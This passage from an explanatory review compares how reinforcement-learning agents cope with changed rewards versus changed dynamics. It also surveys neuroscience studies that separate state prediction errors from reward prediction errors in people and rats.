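Freezing the dynamics model is also risky if the dynamics have changed. The car with socks on its wheels got less reward because it slipped in corners. An agent that froze its dynamics model and retrained its reward head would learn to predict less reward in corners, but it would keep planning as if it had full grip. In one test, Alver and colleagues changed both the reward and the dynamics, making the cells around A slippery when the reward fell. Their agents still adapted, probably because most of the best routes no longer went through those cells. If cells on the way to B had become slippery, the frozen dynamics model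 could have led to bad plans.

The opposite mistake is to treat a reward change as a change in dynamics. Yang's agent recovers from stronger gravity by discarding most of its old replay. Doing the same after the price cut would risk losing B's reward, as DreamerV2 did when its buffer was emptied. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares full and recent replay in DreamerV3 and another agent, but only after changes in dynamics.

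### Untested in later agents

These results are several years old. The ReacherLoCA tests used PlaNet and DreamerV2. Alver and colleagues refer only to "Dreamer", but they took its settings from the 2023 DreamerV2 experiments. No one seems to have published LoCA results for DreamerV3 or a later agent. DreamerV3 still learns its reward head from replay, which is a reason to expect interference from old rewards, but its larger networks and other improvements could change how much it forgets.

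The test also guarantees that the agent visits the place where the reward changed, which an agent in ordinary use may not do. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), for example, a shorter route opened up through lava that had become harmless, but DreamerV2 kept to its old route, which still led to the goal. Its world model still predicted harm from the lava, so imagined practice could not reveal the shortcut. Better replay would not have helped, because the agent had no new experience to store.

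In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) propose a more demanding standard. Their ten desirable properties include learning reusable knowledge before any reward makes it useful, and applying that knowledge when rewards change within the same continuous life. They allow no resets, whereas LoCA returns the agent to a chosen starting area after every episode. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten properties.

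### Replanning with a correct reward model

Even after the reward head has learned the new reward at A, the agent still has to correct its values everywhere else. A decrease in reward can take longer to spread through them than an increase. Suppose the exits are at opposite ends of a straight corridor, and in each sweep the agent recalculates every cell's value from those of its neighbours. The cell next to A had a value of 4 and should now have a value of about 1. But the next cell along still has its old value of 3.88, so the first sweep lowers the value beside A only to 0.97 × 3.88 = 3.76. Outdated values keep being recalculated from other outdated values, and the highest of them shrinks by only about 3% per sweep. The cell ten steps from A starts to favour B after 36 sweeps, whereas an increase in A's reward would reach it in ten.

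An agent with little time for planning has to choose which values to update first. Prioritized sweeping, a standard method, starts with the state whose value differs most from the one implied by its neighbours' values and the predicted reward. When the reward at one exit changes, only the cells next to it have this mismatch at first, and the correction then spreads outward one update at a time.

Pham and Dam (2026), in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, add a second term to the priority, for environments where the rewards change and the dynamics do not:

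priority(s) = |ξ(s)| + β × τ(s).

Here ξ(s) is the disagreement at state s, and β sets the weight of the new term. The main part of τ(s) is

γ × E[ |ξ(X₀)| + γ|ξ(X₁)| + γ²|ξ(X₂)| + … ],

the average discounted disagreement along a walk X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on that starts at s. The agent computes it from its model of the dynamics, which is still valid after the reward change. A state therefore gets a higher priority if it often leads to places where values need correction. The new term reorders only the states that already have some disagreement, so it should matter most when several corrections compete.

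With the same number of updates, the new method corrected the values faster than ordinary prioritized sweeping for every size and budget shown in the main experiment. But computing the extra term takes time. With equal computing time and an exact model, the new method made 785 updates per second against 1,771 for the ordinary method, and its total error during recovery was about twice as large. With a learned model, the two methods were about equal. Pham and Dam therefore claim better planning for a fixed number of updates, not a general gain in speed. They tested only small and medium-sized environments with a separate entry for each state, and only local increases in reward, so their results do not cover a price cut.

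### Old rewards in the context window

Some recent agents use in-context reinforcement learning to adapt without retraining their networks. The network's input, called the context, includes the agent's recent history of observations, actions and rewards. The agent improves because the network has learned to choose better actions when it has more evidence about the task.

Run and Ding explain why a reward change also causes trouble here. A past episode that ended at A with a reward of 4 becomes a bad example to follow once the reward there is cut, but it may still look like the most successful episode in the context. Clearing the replay buffer wouldn't help, because the misleading reward is in the network's input.

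They judge each item in the context by whether it helps now:

value of item c = E[Q with c in the context − Q without c],

where Q is the long-run reward that the agent can expect from its action. A negative result means that the agent would do better without the item. An item's age doesn't settle this, because A might raise its price to 4 again and make the old episodes useful once more.

Suppose the network treats all its context as evidence about one unchanging task, and weighs a price of 4 at A against a price of 1. With the noise assumed earlier, each visit gives 4.5 nats of evidence on average. Twenty visits before the cut give 90 nats in favour of the old price, and cancelling them takes about twenty visits after the cut.

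An old episode can also be misleading only about rewards. The episode that ended at A still shows how to reach A and where the walls are. An agent could keep these movements and mark the old reward as unknown, much as the DreamerV2 version of local forgetting does.

Run and Ding recommend testing each memory method on one change that requires the agent to discard old context and one that requires recovering it. Success on only one of these doesn't show that the agent can tell which of its memories still apply, because an agent that keeps only recent experience can do well when changes never reverse, and one that keeps everything can do well when old conditions return.

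### Why theory favours fixed dynamics

Changing rewards also differ from changing dynamics in theory. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009), in *Online Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent can do nearly as well as the best single policy in hindsight even if an adversary chooses a different reward function for every step, as long as the dynamics stay fixed. Their limit on the agent's regret does not grow with the number of states, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. The agent must know the dynamics in advance. The adversary must also fix the rewards beforehand, without adapting them to the agent's actions, according to the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

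The formula for the value of a plan gives some intuition. With fixed dynamics, a policy's visit counts d(s, a) are the same in every round, so its total reward over T rounds is

Σ d(s, a) × [r₁(s, a) + r₂(s, a) + … + r_T(s, a)].

When only the rewards change, the sum of past rewards for each state and action is enough to compare policies, however erratically the rewards changed. If the dynamics also change from round to round, so does how often a given policy visits each state and action, and summing the rewards this way is no longer enough.

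Jin (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, puts the two cases into one bound. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order

√T + C,

where C measures how much an adversary interferes with the dynamics. If the dynamics are fixed, C is zero and the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. But C can grow as fast as T, and the average then need not shrink at all. Jin notes that earlier work had proved this kind of learning impossible when an adversary has full control of the dynamics.

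The agent can do better if it sees the complete dynamics and losses after each round. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) proves regret bounds for this case, assuming that the effect of the starting state fades quickly. The paper leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T. The 2020 survey cites a shortest-path problem with adversarial rewards and dynamics for which no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

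Most of these results compare the agent with a single fixed policy, which can be a low standard. Suppose A's reward alternates between 4 and 1 from one episode to the next while B always gives 2. Ignoring discounting, always going to A earns 2.5 on average, always going to B earns 2, and switching at the right times earns 3 on average. An agent with no regret against the best fixed policy could still earn 0.5 less per episode than one that switches. *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes* (2022) instead compares the agent with policies that may change over time, again for known dynamics and adversarial rewards.

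When changes are rare, it matters less whether the rewards or the dynamics changed. The bound for DARLING covers both kinds of change because the agent has time to learn the new rules before they change again.

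## Separate state and reward errors in the brain

People and other animals also have to learn both where their actions lead and what the results are worth. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze, then put food in it and tested whether the rats could use what they already knew of the layout. In *States versus Rewards*, Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010) applied the same idea to people in a brain scanner to find out whether the brain computes separate errors for states and rewards.

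### Eighty trials without a reward

Every trial began with the same abstract image. The participant pressed a left or right button, which led to one of two further images with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A second press led, partly by chance, to one of three final images, worth 0, 10 or 25 cents.

In the first session of 80 trials, the final images paid nothing and participants pressed the buttons the computer indicated, so they could learn only which image tended to follow which. During a break they found out what each final image was worth, and in the second session of 80 trials they chose freely and earned money.

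Gläscher and colleagues fitted two kinds of learner to the data. The first learns a map of the task. It estimates T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and when the next state appears it computes the state prediction error

δ_SPE = 1 − T(s, a, s′).

It then raises its estimate for that state by η × δ_SPE, where η is the learning rate, and lowers its estimates for the other states so that the probabilities still sum to 1, as in Wan and colleagues' tables.

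Suppose the learner initially gives each of the two possible second images a probability of 0.5. When one of them appears, the error is 0.5, and the fitted learning rate of 0.21 raises that image's probability to 0.605. If the other image follows the same button press on the next trial, the error is 0.605. Even a learner with the correct probabilities would have an error of 0.3 after the common transition and 0.7 after the rare one.

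The second learner has no map. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each action and corrects it with

δ_RPE = r(s′) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where a′ is the next action and γ is set to 1. Gläscher and colleagues call this the reward prediction error, but as usual in neuroscience, it is a TD error. A rare transition to a poor second image therefore gives a negative reward error before any money is due, together with a large state error. In the second session, the two errors had an average correlation of −0.37. In the first session, the reward error was zero at every step, so only the state error could vary.

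### Two errors in different brain regions

Gläscher and colleagues tested 20 people and excluded two who earned no more than random choices might have. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which accompany neural activity. Activity rose with the state error in the posterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove toward the back of the brain, and in the lateral prefrontal cortex, near the front. It rose with the reward error in the ventral striatum, a deep region that receives a lot of dopamine. The ventral striatum showed no effect of the state error, even at a lenient statistical threshold, and the two cortical regions showed no systematic relation to the reward error. The state signal also appeared in the unrewarded session, except in the left parietal region.

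The participants had learned something useful in that session. On the first free trial, 13 of the 18 chose the better button, although the learner without a map would have had to guess. This is weak evidence, because 18 people choosing at random would do at least as well about 5% of the time. A second analysis is more convincing. With a fixed learning rate, recent transitions count for more, so the order of each person's trials should bias their later choices in a particular way. When Gläscher and colleagues shuffled the trials of the first session 1,000 times, 99.6% of the shuffled versions explained the later choices less well than the real order did.

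People whose right parietal region tracked the state error more closely also made better choices early in the second session (r = 0.57). With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

The state signal could reflect attention to an unexpected image rather than learning. Gläscher and colleagues reasoned that unexpected money should attract at least as much attention, so they compared the state error with the absolute size of the reward error. The state error better explained activity in both the parietal and prefrontal regions, though in the prefrontal region only at a lenient threshold. They acknowledge that their design cannot completely rule out attention.

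A mixture of the two learners fitted the choices best. The map-based learner's weight started at 0.63 and halved about every eight trials, so people soon relied mainly on stored values.

### Swapping rewards or transitions

The rules of that task never changed. Experiments on revaluation do change them, and they can change the rewards and the transitions separately. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* (2024) describes the design. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then see only the last two images of each sequence, with one of two changes:

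- In reward revaluation, the images follow each other as before, but the two rewards trade places.
- In transition revaluation, the two third images trade places, and each still brings its original reward.

Finally, participants say which of the two first images they would rather start from. They have not seen either image since the change, so they have to work out its consequences, much as an agent does in the Local Change Adaptation tests.

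Suppose the sequence 1 → 3 → 5 ends in a reward of 10 and the sequence 2 → 4 → 6 in a reward of 1. After either change, starting from image 1 leads to a reward of 1, so people should switch their preference to image 2. But the two changes produce different errors the first time a person sees the changed sequence from image 3. The errors in the table are calculated without discounting, for a person who had learned the old sequences perfectly.

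| Error | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation |
|---|---|---|
| State error at the third image | 0 | 1 |
| TD error when the third image appears | 0 | −9 |
| TD error when the reward arrives | −9 | 0 |

The TD errors add up to −9 in both cases, so their total doesn't distinguish the two changes, but the state error and the timing of the TD errors do.

According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers have traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of planning with a model. A learner that stores only a value for each starting image would fail in both conditions, while one that plans with an up-to-date map would succeed in both. A learner that uses the successor representation stores how often each state leads to each later one, and multiplies these counts by the current rewards. It succeeds in the first condition because image 1 still leads to image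 5, which is now worth 1. It fails in the second because its stored counts still link image 1 to image 5, which is still worth 10.

Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*, found this asymmetry in two behavioural studies. People revised their choices more readily after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions. They need not have recognised which kind of change had occurred, since a learner with stored counts would show the same asymmetry without classifying the change.

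### State surprise and the speed of learning

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, studied a longer task with a sudden change in transitions. Twelve participants moved through a network of ten images by clicking one of four grey disks below each image, trying to find a goal image they had seen beforehand. Seven of the images formed a path to the goal. At each of these, one disk led forward, one did nothing and two led to one of three "trap" images. The only way out of the traps was back to the start of the path.

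Participants received no sign of progress before they reached the goal. The first search took 118 clicks on average, and later ones took fewer than 20. After the fifth search, the experimenters swapped two images on the path without telling participants. The next search took 68 clicks on average, so people had to explore again but kept much of what they knew. The goal image stayed the same, so the swap did not change the reward.

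Xu and colleagues measure surprise as a constant divided by the probability, under the person's world model, of the image that appeared. This measure rises with Gläscher and colleagues' state error, and does so much more steeply as that error approaches 1. A state error of 0.5 corresponds to a surprise of twice the constant, and an error of 0.99 to 100 times.

In the model that best fitted the choices, surprise made the world model change faster and raised the learning rate for action values, which the person learns directly from experience without planning. That rate was 0.06 after expected transitions and more than eight times as high after very surprising ones. Removing half of an error in a value takes about 11 updates at a rate of 0.06, while a single update at eight times that rate removes almost half. A version of the model without this effect of surprise fitted the choices after the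 swap significantly less well.

Participants hardly used their world model to plan. According to Xu and colleagues, they used it mainly to detect unexpected events. This complicates the view that the two errors each train their own system, because here an error about states changes how fast people learn values.

The model's surprise depends only on transitions. If the experimenters had changed what an image was worth but no transitions, surprise would have stayed low and the action values would have changed at the slow rate. This follows from the equations, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

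They also recorded EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from the same group, with usable data from ten participants. Both surprise and the reward prediction error correlated with the signal about 300 milliseconds after an image appeared. A regression could separate the contribution of surprise from that of reward, but it could not separate reward from the reward prediction error, since both were high mainly when the goal appeared. So the two errors overlap in time at the scalp, whereas Gläscher and colleagues had found them in different brain regions.

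### Dopamine neurons and a change of flavour

Takahashi, Batchelor and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Neurons Respond to Errors in the Prediction of Sensory Features of Expected Rewards*, found that dopamine neurons react when a reward is replaced by a different one of equal value. The neurons should not react to this change if they signalled only errors in value. A notice from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, *Hot Off the Press!* (2018), describes errors in value as a special case of a more general error signal.

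The finding was controversial at first, according to Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who repeated the experiment in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*. Rats smelled an odour, then went to one of two wells for chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally. One well gave three drops and the other gave one. Occasionally the experimenters swapped either the number of drops or the flavours.

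In five rats with intact brains, 46 of the neurons identified as dopamine neurons responded to reward. These neurons fired more when an extra drop arrived and less when an expected drop did not, which is consistent with a reward prediction error. They also fired more when the flavour changed, and this response faded as the rats got used to the new flavour. A hidden preference for one flavour is unlikely to explain the response to flavour changes, because at each swap one well gained the flavour that the other lost.

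A new flavour and an extra drop both raise the average firing of these neurons, so that average cannot serve as a pure reward signal. Earlier work cited in the 2024 paper suggests that the firing also carries information about which reward was unexpected, so the brain may be able to tell the two cases apart.

After damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the neurons responded to neither kind of change. After damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, they kept firing strongly long after the flavour had changed, as if the new flavour were still unexpected, but their response to the number of drops was much less affected. So the two responses depend partly on different inputs, even where the same neurons respond to both errors.

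### Errors about cues with no value

The milk was still a reward, so the value-only account could hold if the brain forecasts the value of each flavour separately. When chocolate replaces vanilla, the chocolate forecast would be too low and the vanilla forecast too high, even though the total value is the same. Dudhabhate and Costa explain that several groups have proposed such parallel value functions.

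In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) gave no reward in the first stage of their experiment. Fourteen rats repeatedly experienced cue A followed by cue B, and cue C followed by cue D. Dopamine release in two parts of the striatum was at first similar for all four cues. It fell as the cues became familiar, but faster and further for B and D, which the preceding cue predicted.

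Two more groups helped to rule out familiarity alone as the reason the response to B and D had faded. In five rats, the experimenters reversed the order of each pair, so that no cue came before B or D, and the response to them returned immediately. In six others, they swapped the second cues, so that A led to D and C led to B. The response rose again, although both cues were familiar and still followed another cue. When one cue later predicted food, the same recording sites showed ordinary reward prediction errors.

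Costa and colleagues argue that parallel value functions cannot easily explain errors about cues that have no value. They think it unlikely that new cues are rewarding in themselves, because dopamine responses to the unpredicted cues A and C should then have grown with training, as responses to a cue paired with food did.

Another account divides the dopamine response into a part that reflects the physical intensity of a stimulus and a part that reflects the reward prediction error. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) proposes that brain regions differ in how they weight the two. This could explain many responses to stimuli that aren't rewarding, such as a puff of air. Intensity alone does not explain why the response to B depended on the preceding cue, since B itself was the same.

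The rat results also fit poorly with the brain scans. Costa and colleagues recorded from the nucleus accumbens, among other sites. This area is part of the ventral striatum, where Gläscher and colleagues detected no state error. The studies differ in species, task and method, and a blood-oxygen signal could miss a small change in dopamine. The separation between regions in the scans is therefore weak evidence that the two errors are separate in dopamine signals.

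### From an error to a change of rule

Some evidence links prediction errors to switching to a different rule. In *Prediction-error signals in anterior cingulate cortex drive task-switching* (2024), mice alternated between blocks in which odours mattered and blocks in which images did. They adapted after a single error in 51% of the switches from odours to images. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex that signalled prediction errors were more active before these fast switches than before slower ones, and running speed did not explain the difference.

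The mice already knew both rules, so an error could prompt them to return to the other rule without indicating whether a reward or a transition had changed. Gläscher and colleagues measured both errors but never changed the rules, and Xu and colleagues changed only transitions. Takahashi and colleagues changed both the amount and the flavour of the reward, but did not test whether the rats used a mismatch between two errors to identify which had changed. These experiments support the view that animals and people compute errors about states as well as rewards, and that the two can affect learning differently, but they do not show that the brain compares the errors to identify the kind of change.

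A test of that idea could use both kinds of revaluation on the same people, without warning and with equal effects on the final reward. It would have to measure both errors when the change happens, then check whether the two together predict which belief each person revises, the one about what an image is worth or the one about which image comes next.
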